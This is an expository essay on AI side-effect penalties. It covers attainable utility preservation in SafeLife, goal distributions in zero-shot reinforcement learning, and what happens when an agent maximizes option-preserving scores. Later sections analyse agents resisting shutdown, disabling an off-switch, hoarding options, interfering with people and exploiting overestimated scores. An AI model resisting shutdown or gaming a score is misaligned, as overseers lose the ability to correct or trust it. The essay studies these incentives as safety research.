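In the sweep, AUP with the default settings earned 98 per cent of PPO's reward and caused just over half its side effects. In the main comparison, the same settings on the same task had cut side effects to 27.8 per cent of PPO's. The sweep used fewer sets of levels and averaged the last 100 episodes, and Turner and colleagues note that AUP's performance is sensitive to which levels the generator produces. The size of the reduction on this task is therefore uncertain, somewhere between roughly a half and three-quarters.

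"Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments" describes the poor results with four and eight goals as surprising. In the Options gridworld, AUP had needed about five random goals to do well, and adding goals had reduced side effects without hurting task performance. The paper offers no specific explanation and suggests that researchers would need better ways to interpret the learned Q-functions.

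The design of the sweep may be part of the answer. Turner and colleagues write that settings not under test kept their defaults, and the default code has one number. A goal made from such a code can only be that number, perhaps multiplied by a constant. The four or eight goals would then all have had the same optimal policies, and each extra network would have estimated the same ability again. If so, the sweep tested how AUP performs with several imperfect estimates of one ability, not whether a broader set of goals would protect more.

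Longer codes allow different goals, because each goal is then a weighted sum of several numbers with random weights. Turner and colleagues found that the agents had more trouble learning these goals, and suggest that poor Q-functions made the penalty less useful. A reviewer objected that the effect of a longer code therefore can't be separated from the effect of learning its Q-function badly. Better training might reverse the result. The sweep gave one sign of this, since a code of 16 numbers showed the potential to cut side effects considerably without lowering the reward when every episode took place in a new level.

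With a one-number code, AUP's reward also fell as the number of levels grew. Turner and colleagues first attributed this to PPO generalizing poorly. A reviewer questioned this because the agent trained with PPO alone hardly got worse on either measure. The published paper instead suggests that one number can't properly encode so many levels, which would make the auxiliary reward noisier. Even with its worst code length, AUP caused fewer side effects than PPO for every number of levels tested.

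At the highest penalty weights, the agent stopped moving. A motionless agent causes no side effects, so designers judging a penalty have to check both the side-effect score and whether the agent still does its task.

### Why a single goal might be enough

As with the gridworlds, Turner and colleagues suspect that attainable utilities are correlated across goals, so that losing a pattern would change the attainable utility of almost any goal. This would explain why one goal can be enough, but not why four or eight did worse. The test with the task's own reward also shows that the correlation doesn't hold for every goal.

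On append-still-easy and append-spawn, AUP reached PPO's final level of reward at about the same time as PPO, although it had spent its first 1.1 million steps on the autoencoder and the auxiliary Q-function. Once it started on the task, it learned faster than PPO. Turner and colleagues' second hypothesis is that the penalty may act as a shaping reward, an extra signal that guides an agent towards good behaviour on its task. Designers usually need to know the task to construct such a signal, but this one came from random play.

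If this is right, part of the reduction in side effects may have little to do with preserving options. An agent that has learned not to create and destroy cells needlessly will do its task more efficiently and break fewer patterns. Wainwright and Eckersley found that even without a penalty, agents' side effects fell by 30 to 50 per cent early in training as they learned to focus on the task. The improvement then stopped, so efficiency alone is unlikely to account for AUP's largest reductions, though nobody has measured how much of those reductions it explains.

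Wainwright and Eckersley had also found that penalties almost always reduced performance. Turner and colleagues reply that a trade-off between safety and performance may be unavoidable for optimal policies but not for learned ones. A trained agent is far from optimal, so a penalty can make it both safer and more successful. As agents get better at their tasks, this benefit could disappear, and the detours would then only lower performance.

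### A useful penalty and a poor score

With one goal, there is nothing to average, so the attainable utility of a SafeLife board only estimates how much of one quantity the agent can collect. This estimate is useless for ranking states by the options they leave open, for the same reason that the earlier single-goal distribution was.

AUP can still succeed, because it only needs an auxiliary goal whose attainable value changes when the agent breaks something. The goal need not be worth pursuing, and a high value need not mean that the agent has many options.

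The SafeLife results are therefore good evidence that penalizing changes in one learned value can reduce damage, but they don't validate average attainable utility over many goals as a measure of retained options. To test that, researchers would need to draw many goals, compute the average in various SafeLife positions, and check whether agents in high-scoring positions do better at new goals. The 2022 gridworld experiment with 1,000 new goals included the last step, but only in two small worlds. Turner concedes in the dissertation that calling AUP "conservative" on the basis of the gridworld and SafeLife experiments is an informal judgment.

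He later also called it a misconception to treat reward functions as specifying goals, which affects how to interpret the third stage of training. An agent trained with the AUP penalty may have learned habits that were rarely penalized in its eight levels, such as keeping away from dense clusters of cells, without trying to preserve any ability. These habits would produce the same score on those levels as trying to preserve abilities, but they could fail elsewhere.

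### What the reviewers questioned

The paper by Turner and colleagues appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2020. One of its five reviewers called the work ground-breaking but wanted readers to treat it only as a proof of concept that AUP can scale. The same reviewer observed that the difference between the encoder and the random projection shows that the choice of auxiliary goals matters. Another noted large overlaps between the results of AUP and PPO, and asked what a lower side-effect score would mean in a more realistic environment.

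The first reviewer also asked whether an agent trained for longer would overfit its single auxiliary reward and cause more damage. The team continued three runs per task to 15 million steps. Side effects fell further on the three static tasks, by 12 to 53 per cent, but rose by 17 per cent on append-spawn. These results are mildly reassuring, though three runs are few for a method whose results vary so much between sets of levels.

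AUP may be hard to use outside games for two reasons. A realistic environment may have no clear equivalent of doing nothing, and a long period of random exploration may be impractical. In a factory, a robot that acted at random for 100,000 steps could break the equipment that the penalty is meant to protect. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that AUP doesn't prevent damaging mistakes during training. Each AUP run also took about eight hours on a graphics processor, compared with six for PPO, mainly because of the preliminary stages.

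### SafeLife after 2020

In October 2020, Partnership on AI's *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* announced a public competition on fixed levels that agents don't see in training. Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* benchmark page defines its score as

75 · (share of available reward) + 25 · (1 − steps/1000) − 200 · (share of patterns disrupted).

An agent that collects all the reward in 300 steps but disrupts a tenth of the patterns scores 72.5. If it disrupts half of them, it scores −7.5, worse than an agent that never moves. Practised humans scored in the low to mid 90s, far above the trained agents of the time. Turner and colleagues had tested AUP on only one of the benchmark's three tasks, append-spawn. Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* project page lists no posts after the leaderboard launch.

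In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) also used SafeLife, but they didn't test AUP, which they considered complementary to their method. They trained a safety agent solely to avoid side effects, then penalized the main agent when its action probabilities differed from the safety agent's. A safety agent trained on one task also worked when paired with agents learning other tasks, and they tested the results on 100 levels outside the training set. However, the safety agent learned from SafeLife's own measure of impact at every step, whereas AUP gets no such signal.

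The closest thing to a follow-up on AUP itself is *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Navigation Environments*, an undated student project by Saxena and Crowley at Oregon State University. Their agent only has to reach an exit without disturbing green cells. They used a neural network with fixed random weights to generate the auxiliary rewards, so they needed no autoencoder. One version learned the task and the auxiliary Q-functions together in a single network, which took 100,000 steps instead of two million and did not require a no-op.

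| Agent | Lowest side-effect score |
|---|---|
| DQN without a penalty | 5.165 |
| AUP in separate stages | 3 |
| Joint training, 1 goal | 2.861 |
| Joint training, 2 goals | 2.806 |
| Joint training, 4 goals | 2 |
| Joint training, 8 goals | 2 |

Here, more goals went with fewer side effects, as in the gridworlds and unlike in the 2020 sweep. The goals also appear to have been less repetitive, since they didn't all derive from one number. But Saxena and Crowley give only each agent's best score, without averages or any measure of spread, so the trend may be due to chance. A variant that learned the penalty directly usually ran out of time before reaching the exit, and Saxena and Crowley lacked the computing power to finish testing a variant with a memory.

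The comparison between acting and doing nothing has stayed in use longer than the SafeLife benchmark. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) applies it to Q-values for imagined situations, but penalizes only changes for the worse. The percentages for the four SafeLife tasks still come from the original 2020 experiments, which used small networks and tested agents on levels they had already seen.

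## Drawing random goals in large environments

In SafeLife, AUP needed attainable utilities for only one goal. A score of retained options needs them for many goals, and learning each one separately, as the gridworld agents did, would take too long in a large environment. A single network could instead take a description of any goal as an extra input and estimate the attainable utility for that goal, even for goals it wasn't trained on.

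Researchers have built such networks for zero-shot reinforcement learning. They train an agent without specifying its task, then give it a reward function to pursue with no further training. Averaging the network's outputs over random goals would estimate average attainable utility, although its developers use it only to choose actions.

The network can handle many goals only if a short code can describe each one. In *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings*, Frans, Park and colleagues (2024) compute the code from the rewards of 32 sample states and train the code to predict the rewards of other states. If every state's reward is independent, the 32 known rewards contain no information about the rest, and only the full list of rewards describes the goal. They therefore draw random goals with some structure, and the type of structure affects which losses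 of options an average over the goals can reveal.

### Five kinds of random goal

*Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) defines four kinds of goal distribution meant to assume as little as possible about later tasks: independent noise, smooth rewards, single targets and several weighted targets. Frans and colleagues also use random neural networks.

Suppose a warehouse robot can drive along an aisle to any of 1,000 numbered bays and stay there, with γ so close to 1 that travel time hardly matters. An accident then permanently closes 100 bays but leaves the aisle open. The cause could be a flood in the last 100 bays, a collapsed shelf across bays 401 to 500, or fallen pallets in every tenth bay, starting with the fifth. The table shows how much the robot's POWER falls if rewards lie between 0 and 1. These figures come from calculations using simple versions of the definitions,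 not from experiments.

| Kind of goal | Flood | Collapsed shelf | Scattered pallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent noise | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Smooth rewards | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Single target | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Ten weighted targets | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Linear function of bay number | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

With independent noise, the robot almost always finds another bay nearly as good as its favourite. Ollivier draws the noise from a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, so losses are somewhat easier to detect. Losing 100 of 1,000 bays then lowers the best bay's reward from an average of 3.24 standard deviations above the mean to 3.21. Ollivier's rewards also vary more in states that are rare in the training data. A state that appears a hundredth as often as another has rewards about ten times as large, so losing it could matter more.

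Smooth rewards are similar in neighbouring states. The table uses a crude version, with one reward for each block of 100 bays. The flood and the shelf each remove a whole block, but the pallets leave 90 usable bays in every block, so the robot can still get every reward. Ollivier instead defines neighbours as states that follow each other in the training data. This could make sudden damage harder to detect, because the states just before and just after a lathe breaks are neighbours, and a smooth goal may give them similar rewards. The effect is weaker if the data contain few breakages.

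A single-target goal rewards only one state. If every state is equally likely to be the target, the score falls in proportion to the number of states the agent can no longer reach. Krakovna and colleagues used such goals and expected them to cover more complex ones, since an agent that has broken neither of two vases can also do a task that needs both.

With several weighted targets, the robot can go to its second choice if its first is closed. For ten targets with uniform random weights, POWER falls from 0.909 to 0.899. Ollivier also allows negative weights, which mark places to avoid, and closing those places does not make the robot worse off. If the weights are normally distributed and suitably scaled, the distribution of goals approaches independent noise as the number of targets grows.

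The last kind of goal passes a description of the state through a neural network with random weights and uses the output as the reward. Frans and colleagues use linear functions, the simplest case, and small two-layer networks. In the table, half the linear goals reward high bay numbers and half reward low ones, so the best bay is always at one end of the warehouse. The flood therefore affects the measure, but the collapsed shelf doesn't. A two-layer network can give the middle the highest reward, but it usually gives adjacent bays similar rewards, so it would barely reveal the effect of the pallets.

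These goals also depend on which numbers describe the state. Frans and colleagues trained a four-legged robot in a maze and left its location out of the linear goals because the scale of the location values made training unstable. If someone sealed off half the maze, the average attainable utility over those linear goals alone would stay the same unless the change also restricted how the robot could move.

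All five kinds would miss a different sort of loss. Suppose the bay gates start locking behind the robot, so it can enter any bay but never leave. Because the goals reward individual states, the robot's best plan was already to go to the bay with the highest reward and stay there. Its POWER in the aisle therefore stays the same, even though it can no longer patrol or carry goods between bays.

### Features that leave out most states

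Ollivier mainly asks how an agent should represent its environment if its later goals come from a known distribution. The agent summarizes each goal as a code, using a few features that each assign a number to every state. For each feature, it multiplies each state's reward by the feature's value there and averages over the states in the data. It then rescales the results to get the code. Goals with the same code lead to the same policy, and Ollivier proves that the best policy for a code is the one optimal for the average of all goals that share it.

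The goal distribution therefore affects what the features represent. Dense Gaussian goals give almost every state some reward. With these goals, the agent learns to visit the states where the features, weighted by the code, are highest, and training then raises the weighted features in the states it visits. As these two steps alternate, a small initial advantage for one state can keep growing, which produces narrow features that are close to zero almost everywhere.

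Ollivier works out the extreme case, in which the agent has only one feature and can jump directly to any state. The feature ends up positive in one state, negative in another and zero everywhere else, and the agent goes to whichever of those two states has the higher reward under the goal. The result also holds approximately if the agent needs several steps to travel, provided γ is close to 1 and the agent can reach every state and stay there. It still holds with smooth Gaussian rewards, but the two states then tend to be far apart, because nearby states have similar rewards and checking both provides little extra information.

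In the warehouse, an agent that checks two bays can expect a reward 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of all 1,000 bays offers one 3.24 above. If designers used this agent's learned values to score its options, an accident that closed the other 998 bays would not change the score.

Single-target goals require different features. If a feature is zero almost everywhere, most single-target goals have a code of zero and the agent can't tell where the target is. Ollivier therefore suggests training on a mixture of dense goals and sparse goals, which reward only a few states. Training can simply alternate between the two kinds, because the expected performance on a mixture is the weighted average of the performance on each. Ollivier says it is unclear how much this would reduce the narrowness.

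These results are only indirect evidence about attainable utility as a measure of options, because they concern how well an agent performs on later tasks. Ollivier doesn't score states by the options they leave open. The results do show that a goal distribution chosen to favour no state can produce an agent that ignores nearly all states.

### How much the training goals matter

Frans and colleagues tested several mixtures in the maze. They gave every agent the same amount of training, then scored it on four groups of tasks, where higher scores are better.

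| Training goals | Reach a location | Move in a direction | Random reward landscape | Follow a path | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single targets | 66.0 | 6.6 | 23.5 | 8.3 | 26.1 |
| Linear functions | 6.0 | 55.5 | 14.4 | 50.5 | 31.6 |
| Neural networks | 24.0 | −6.6 | 18.5 | 65.4 | 25.3 |
| Single targets and linear | 54.0 | 67.1 | 10.7 | 55.8 | 46.9 |
| All three | 48.8 | 55.2 | 21.3 | 63.8 | 47.3 |

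An agent trained on single targets could reach locations but barely move in a required direction, while linear goals had the opposite effect. Training on both kinds of goal helped greatly. Adding goals defined by neural networks made almost no difference to the average score, though it changed the scores for individual groups of tasks. Frans and colleagues call their choice of distribution "somewhat ad hoc" and don't know whether a generally best one exists.

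A more recent study changed only how the training goals were drawn. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, start from the usual practice of defining a goal as a random direction in a space of d learned features. They prove that if all directions are equally likely, the variance in reward between policies, averaged over goals, is

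(λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)/d,

where the λs measure how much the agent's possible behaviours vary along d perpendicular directions. The environment limits what the agent can do, so extra features eventually add little variation. If the λs add up to 10 in total, the average variance is 0.2 with 50 features but only 0.01 with 1,000. Good and bad policies then earn almost the same reward for a typical goal, and training noise can hide the difference.

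Bendib and colleagues instead took goals from recorded behaviour. They cut the recordings into short stretches, added up the discounted features along each stretch, and used the direction of the total as a goal. They then fitted a probability distribution to these goals and trained agents on samples from it. In tests on three simulated robots, these agents matched or beat agents trained on random directions in all 15 comparisons, and performed 20 per cent better on average. With 750 or more features, the agents trained on random directions failed almost completely on two of the robots, while those trained on the sampled goals performed much better.

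Adding random directions back into the mixture usually made performance worse. This doesn't contradict the benefit that Frans and colleagues found, because their mixture combined goals that taught different skills, while most random directions in a large feature space teach the agent very little.

The way the recordings were cut also affected the score. Goals based on whole recordings gave the four-legged robot a score of 421, compared with 634 for random directions and 704 for the fitted distribution. Bendib and colleagues explain that the robot often failed to recover after a mistake, so these goals mostly rewarded failure.

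The tests used tasks such as walking, running and jumping, which suit goals taken from physically possible behaviour. Recordings have a more serious drawback for measuring retained options, because behaviour that is possible but rare in the data may be underrepresented, as Bendib and colleagues acknowledge. Many options worth keeping have never been used, and a goal distribution based on past behaviour could give them almost no weight.

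### Why sampling more goals isn't enough

An estimate of average attainable utility can be wrong because designers sampled too few goals, because the goals differ from those that matter, or because the network learned their values badly. Only the first error shrinks reliably as the number of sampled goals grows. If attainable utility, or its change after an accident, has a standard deviation of σ across goals, the standard error of an average over n independent goals is

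σ/√n.

In the flood example with single-target goals, one goal in ten loses its full value of 1 and the others lose nothing, so the average loss is 0.1 and the standard deviation is √(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.3. The standard error is 0.03 with 100 goals, 0.003 with 10,000, and 0.0003 with a million.

Suppose the flooded bays hold spare parts that half of the warehouse's future jobs will need. The average loss for the goals that matter is then 0.5, but sampling more single targets only brings the estimate closer to 0.1. If the network also wrongly predicts that the robot can still get 40 per cent of the reward for targets in flooded bays, the estimate approaches 0.06. Sampling a million goals would make this estimate very precise, but it would still be about 0.44 too low.

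Learning errors that vary independently from goal to goal would average out, but gaps in the training data can affect many goals in the same direction. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) trained agents in a simple maze on data sets of different sizes and quality. The smaller or poorer the data set, the higher the values the standard method predicted, even though the agents performed badly. In another test, Jeen removed every leftward move from the data. The standard method overestimated the value of the missing moves, and its agent failed to reach either of two targets. An agent trained with a version that lowered the estimated value of unrecorded actions reached both. A score based on the standard method could therefore credit an agent with the most options in the situations its training data covers least.

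*A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues, 2025) divides the error for a given goal into three parts. Error can come from an imperfect search over policies, an inaccurate encoding of the reward function, or a network with too little training data or capacity. In its experiment on a gridworld with 104 states, different methods had similar total errors, but the three parts contributed in different proportions. All three affect the estimated value of each goal, so sampling more goals doesn't remove them.

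An inaccurate code is a particular problem for goals about rare situations. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the usual way of computing the code, a least-squares fit to the rewards, can favour the majority of states. The fitted goal may then assign high rewards to states where the real goal gives low ones, and vice versa. If a goal concerns one rarely used machine, the fit may be good on average but wrong about that machine.

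Learning errors also limit how small a loss the score can detect. With independent uniform rewards, closing 100 bays lowers POWER by about 0.0001, so an error of 0.01 in the estimated change would be about 90 times the loss.

### Drawing goals from human tasks

Krakovna and colleagues say their method replaces the problem of defining side effects with the simpler one of defining possible future tasks. Designers could choose tasks that people are likely to want done, instead of treating every state as an equally likely target. Frans and colleagues made a modest change of this kind, without changing their algorithm, by adding random goals that depended only on the robot's position or velocity.

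Suppose one of a warehouse's 1,000 bays contains an emergency shower for chemical burns. If the goal is to reach a randomly drawn bay, and all bays are equally likely, blocking the shower lowers POWER by only 0.001. If the goal is drawn from the warehouse manager's list of 20 equally likely tasks, one of which requires access to the shower, the loss is 0.05. Using the list also avoids counting interchangeable bays as separate options, unless someone has a reason to distinguish them.

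However, blocking a bay that no listed task needs would now leave the measure unchanged, even though the manager may have forgotten an important use for it. Relevant goals make the measure more sensitive to known needs, but it no longer treats all bays equally and leaves some unforeseen needs unprotected.

Designers could combine both kinds of goals. If they take 80 per cent from the manager's list and 20 per cent from random targets, blocking the shower lowers POWER by about 0.04, and blocking an unlisted bay lowers it by 0.0002. The second loss is no longer zero, but it is so small that a learned score could easily fail to reflect it. Giving random targets more weight would make the loss easier to detect but would leave less weight for the known tasks.

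The manager could also build the list from records of past jobs, with less guesswork. But if nobody has needed the emergency shower so far, the records won't include it, and someone who understands what it is for would have to add it to the list.

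## What changes when the quantity is maximized

So far, designers have mostly used average attainable utility to stop an agent from doing damage, but they could also ask the agent to increase it. For example, a warehouse manager who can't foresee every future job might tell a capable agent to gather money, tools and floor space, which would help with almost any job. The manager could decide later how to use them.

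A well-known argument in AI safety depends on this kind of plan. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) imagines that AI systems with goals of their own control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the rest. The AI systems can plan for their goals from the start, while people don't yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano assumes that this doesn't matter much, because whatever the AI systems do to shape the distant future, a group of people with similar resources can do something analogous and gain about as much influence, in a form they can decide later how to use. If people formed 99 groups, each as effective as the AI systems, they should by symmetry end up with about 99 per cent of the influence.

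Christiano doesn't think the assumption is strictly true, but he considers it a good enough approximation to reason with. He lists eleven ways it could fail. For example, an AI that cares only about paperclips could threaten to release a plague, and people can't copy that strategy because they need to survive.

In the discussion below the post, Christiano says that an AI working for people, even if it understands nothing about its user, should do at least as well as an AI that looks for a strategy useful for many different long-term goals. Looking for such a strategy is close to maximizing average attainable utility, except that people, not the agent, have to end up with the influence. The argument gives people a reason to want flexible influence, but it doesn't show that an agent can safely maximize a score for it.

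### A hub with two rooms

Suppose an agent stands in a hub with doors to two rooms. At each step it can wait in the hub or enter a room, which it can never leave. Each goal gives the three places independent rewards, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. By the n/(n + 1) rule, the hub's POWER is 3/4 and each room's is 1/2 for any discount factor.

The agent also has one chance to open a third room, with or without permanently sealing one of the old ones. If it waits, the chance passes. The table compares each action with waiting. The first column gives the change in POWER, which a maximizer tries to increase. The second gives the absolute change in attainable utility, averaged over goals, which is what AUP penalizes (before scaling, and with γ close to 1).

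| Action | Change in the average | Average size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 |
| Enter a room | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Open a third room | +0.05 | 0.05 |
| Swap a room for a new one | 0 | 0.1 |

Entering a room doesn't help any goal, so both figures in that row come from the fall in the expected best reward from 3/4 to 1/2. Opening a third room raises it from 3/4 to 4/5 without hurting any goal.

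The agent still has three places after the swap, so the average stays at 3/4. But the sealed room was the best of the four places for a quarter of the goals, and the new room is the best for another quarter. For these goals, attainable utility changes by the gap between the best and second-best of four random numbers, which averages 4/5 − 3/5 = 0.2. It falls for the first quarter, rises for the second, and stays the same for the rest, so the average size of the change is 0.1.

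An agent that only minimizes the penalty can keep it at zero by doing nothing. Turner and colleagues chose AUP's stepwise baseline partly so that doing nothing would never have a penalty. When an agent maximizes average attainable utility instead, each additional place it can reach adds less than the one before, but the gain never reaches zero. An agent with no other goal will therefore keep opening doors until none are left.

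The effect on shutdown is more serious. Suppose someone is about to switch the agent off, and an agent that is off can attain nothing for any goal. Resisting then raises the average by 0.75, fifteen times as much as opening the third room. AUP would penalize this change. The agent that disabled its off-switch in the Correction gridworld did so only for the sake of its task, but an agent that maximizes the average has a reason to resist even without a task.

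The average can also stay the same or rise when a swap ruins particular goals. If the sealed room held the only emergency shower and the new one is a broom cupboard, a maximizer has no preference between swapping and waiting. If sealing the shower room opened two cupboards, it would choose to seal it, because the average would again rise by 0.05, even though a fifth of the goals would lose their best place. Krakovna and colleagues point out a similar problem with empowerment. An agent that replaces the sushi on a conveyor belt with a vase may have as much empowerment as before, so a penalty on lost empowerment wouldn't stop it from letting the vase break.

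### Options the agent never uses

A pure maximizer of POWER never enters either room, because entering would lower its POWER by 0.25. Yet for two-thirds of the goals, an agent pursuing the goal would enter a room immediately. The hub has higher POWER than the rooms because an agent there could learn its goal and then act on it, but an agent whose reward is POWER itself never has a reason to act on any goal.

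This behaviour differs from the power-seeking that Turner and colleagues study in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, where one action seeks more power than another if it leads to higher POWER on average. An agent with an ordinary goal may seek power for a while because it helps with the goal, then give it up to finish the job, whereas a maximizer of POWER never gives it up.

Adding a task can lead the agent to give up options. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 for every step in the first room, plus β times its POWER at every step. It then receives 0.75β per step in the hub and 1 + 0.5β per step in the room, so it enters the room only if β is below 4. If β is above 4, it stays in the hub forever.

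In the delayed-announcement game, the agent gathers options because it expects to learn the true goal, and it pursues that goal once the human reveals it. Christiano's flexible influence also includes a later stage when people decide what to do. Designers who make the score a target have to add this stage themselves.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

Krakovna and colleagues tested a reward for keeping options open, which they added to the reward for the agent's current task. In state s, the extra reward is

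r(s) = β · D(s) · Σ F(i) · V_i(s), with the sum over possible future tasks i.

Each future task i is to reach one particular state, and F(i) is the probability of that task, which they set equal for all states. V_i(s) is the expected value of γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to reach that state from s. They interpret 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at any given step, so D(s) is 1 − γ while the task is running and 1 when it is over. To keep the agent from hoarding options, they chose the highest weight β that still let it complete its current task.

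On its own, this reward gives the agent a reason to stop people from making future tasks impossible. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and define it as departing from a default policy, such as doing nothing, for any purpose other than the current task.

They demonstrate the problem with only two states. These could be a meal on the table (state 0) and a meal that a person has eaten (state 1). By default, the person eats the meal at the next step and nobody can undo it. The agent can instead keep the meal away from the person indefinitely. From the second step on, the total discounted rewards are

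- γβ · F(1) if the person eats, because only the task of having the meal eaten can succeed
- γβ · (F(0) + γF(1)) if the agent keeps the meal, because both tasks remain possible, one of them a step later.

Interfering is better whenever F(0) is greater than (1 − γ) · F(1). At γ = 0.99, this holds unless the designers consider the second task at least a hundred times as likely as the first. If the two tasks are equally likely, keeping the meal almost doubles the later reward.

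### The baseline filter

To remove this incentive, Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent with an imaginary reference agent that has followed the default policy since the start of the episode. Both then try to complete the same future task, and the agent gets its reward only once both have reached the goal state. If the agent needs N steps and the reference agent needs N′, the task's value becomes the expected value of γ^max(N, N′). In a world without chance events, this is the smaller of the two agents' separate values. If the person would have eaten the meal by default, the reference agent can't complete any task that needs the meal, so the agent gains nothing by keeping the meal.

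In a deterministic environment, an agent with no current task provably can't collect more of this extra reward than it would by following the default policy. The reward for each task depends on the later of the agent's arrival and the reference agent's, which can't come before the reference agent's own. The agent can therefore get at most what the reference agent would get alone, and it gets exactly that by following the default policy. The theorem covers only the incentives that the extra reward creates, so an agent whose task rewards it for taking the meal would still take it.

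In the hub, the same rule counts only the smaller of each goal's values after acting and after waiting. Opening a third room then leaves the score unchanged, entering a room lowers it by 0.25, and the swap lowers it by 0.05. An agent with no task again can't do better than waiting, because the rule no longer rewards gains. For the same reason, the rule would be of no use to people who want an agent to gather flexible influence. Krakovna and colleagues note that in deterministic environments it creates the same incentives as relative reachability, which penalizes only losses. The rule also doesn't penalize resisting shutdown, so a task can still make resistance worthwhile.

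Chance events weaken the guarantee. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a person will knock over a vase. Krakovna and colleagues want the agent to leave the person alone if they are going to knock it over, and to avoid breaking the vase if they aren't. But if chance plays out independently for the agent and the reference agent, the vase survives in both worlds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 when the agent does nothing, and with probability 0.9 when it stops the person. Interfering therefore increases the reward for tasks that need the vase. Comparing the agent with a default in which chance events turn out the same way would solve this, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do that outside a simulation.

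### Results in five gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in the sushi and box worlds described earlier, in a world with a vase on the shortest path, and in two versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. In the Sokoban worlds, the agent has to collect two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in its way. It can reach the coins sooner by pushing the boxes against walls, where they get stuck. The agents estimated their reward from samples of ten future tasks. The table gives the average number of interferences (for sushi) or side effects (for the other worlds) per episode.

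| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact values | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks with filter, exact values | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, neural network | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks with filter, neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

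Without the filter, the agent with exact values made a detour in every episode to take the sushi off the belt, but with the filter it went straight to its goal. The filter didn't change the number of side effects in the other worlds, where only the agent moves.

The exact method ran out of memory in the largest world, so only the neural-network agents could be tested there. They caused about a third as many side effects as an agent without the extra reward. The evidence against interference comes from a single world, where the belt moves one square after every action. The theorem already covers such predictable worlds, so the experiment doesn't show how well the filter works when outcomes are random.

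### Why maximization finds overestimated states

The values in the hub were exact. If an agent has to estimate them, the state with the highest estimate is likely to be one that it overestimates. Smith and Winkler (2006) explain in *The Optimizer's Curse* that decision-makers who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if the estimates are correct on average. If three states are equally good and the errors in their estimated scores are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate will be too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With 1,000 such states, it will be too high by 3.24.

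Such errors also affect a penalty, since the agent will prefer harmful actions whose penalties it underestimates. But AUP calculates penalties by comparing each action with the no-op, so whatever the errors, the penalty for doing nothing is exactly zero and no other action can have a negative penalty. The penalty therefore never gives the agent a reason to act rather than do nothing. A maximizer, by contrast, has a reason to go to any state where it overestimates the quantity.

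Averaging over more goals doesn't help if the errors all point in the same direction, and Q-learning tends to produce errors of this kind. It updates each value using the highest estimate among the next actions, which is usually an overestimate. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), Thrun and Schwartz first studied this in 1993. If there are m actions and the errors are uniformly distributed between −ε and ε, each update can overestimate the value by up to

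γε · (m − 1)/(m + 1).

The bias reaches this limit when all actions are equally good. The limit follows from the same rule that gave the hub's POWER, but the random numbers here are errors rather than rewards.

Suppose one control panel has two buttons and another has ten, all the buttons do the same thing, and errors are at most 0.1 on POWER's scale. At γ = 0.99, a single update overestimates the value by 0.033 at the first panel and by 0.081 at the second. The difference of 0.048 favours the second panel for every goal and is almost as large as the gain from opening a real third room. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) adds that the error then spreads to the states from which the agent can reach the overestimated one. The usual remedy removes part of the bias by choosing the best action with one set of estimates and evaluating it with another.

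An agent can exploit a score even when it computes the score exactly. Interchangeable parking spots counted as separate options when every state had its own random reward. A designer comparing two yards can notice and correct this, but an agent that maximizes the score has a reason to paint more spots. In the hub, a chalk line dividing one room into two places would raise POWER by 0.05, as much as building a new room, if the state description recorded which side of the line the agent was on. The agent would draw lines first because drawing a line takes less work than building a room.

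Optimization can exploit a model's errors even if the model is very accurate on its training data, as *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an extreme case in which the model is accurate and well calibrated, the data are randomized, and fitting and evaluation use separate samples. The model's form is slightly wrong, and the treatment it recommends has a predicted outcome close to the best possible one but a true outcome of zero. The model is accurate on average over the original data, but optimization picks a treatment for which it is badly wrong.

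An agent that searches for states with many options can go wrong in the same way, because it leaves the situations in which it learned its estimates. If it overestimates values in parts of its environment where it has little data, as in Jeen's maze experiments, it will favor those parts.

### Caps on the score or on impact

Designers could cap the score, giving no credit above a certain level. If they cap the hub's score at 0.75, the agent has no reason to open a third room. However, it still has a reason to resist shutdown, which would drop its score from the cap to zero, and the cap doesn't prevent swaps. Uncertainty also weakens a cap, because an agent that is only 99 per cent sure it has reached the cap can still raise its expected score by opening another door in case it is wrong.

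They could instead limit how much the agent changes. Turner (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, compares two ways of doing this. With a hard limit, the agent picks the most useful plan whose impact is no greater than some allowance. With a scaled penalty, it picks the plan with the highest value of

utility − impact/allowance.

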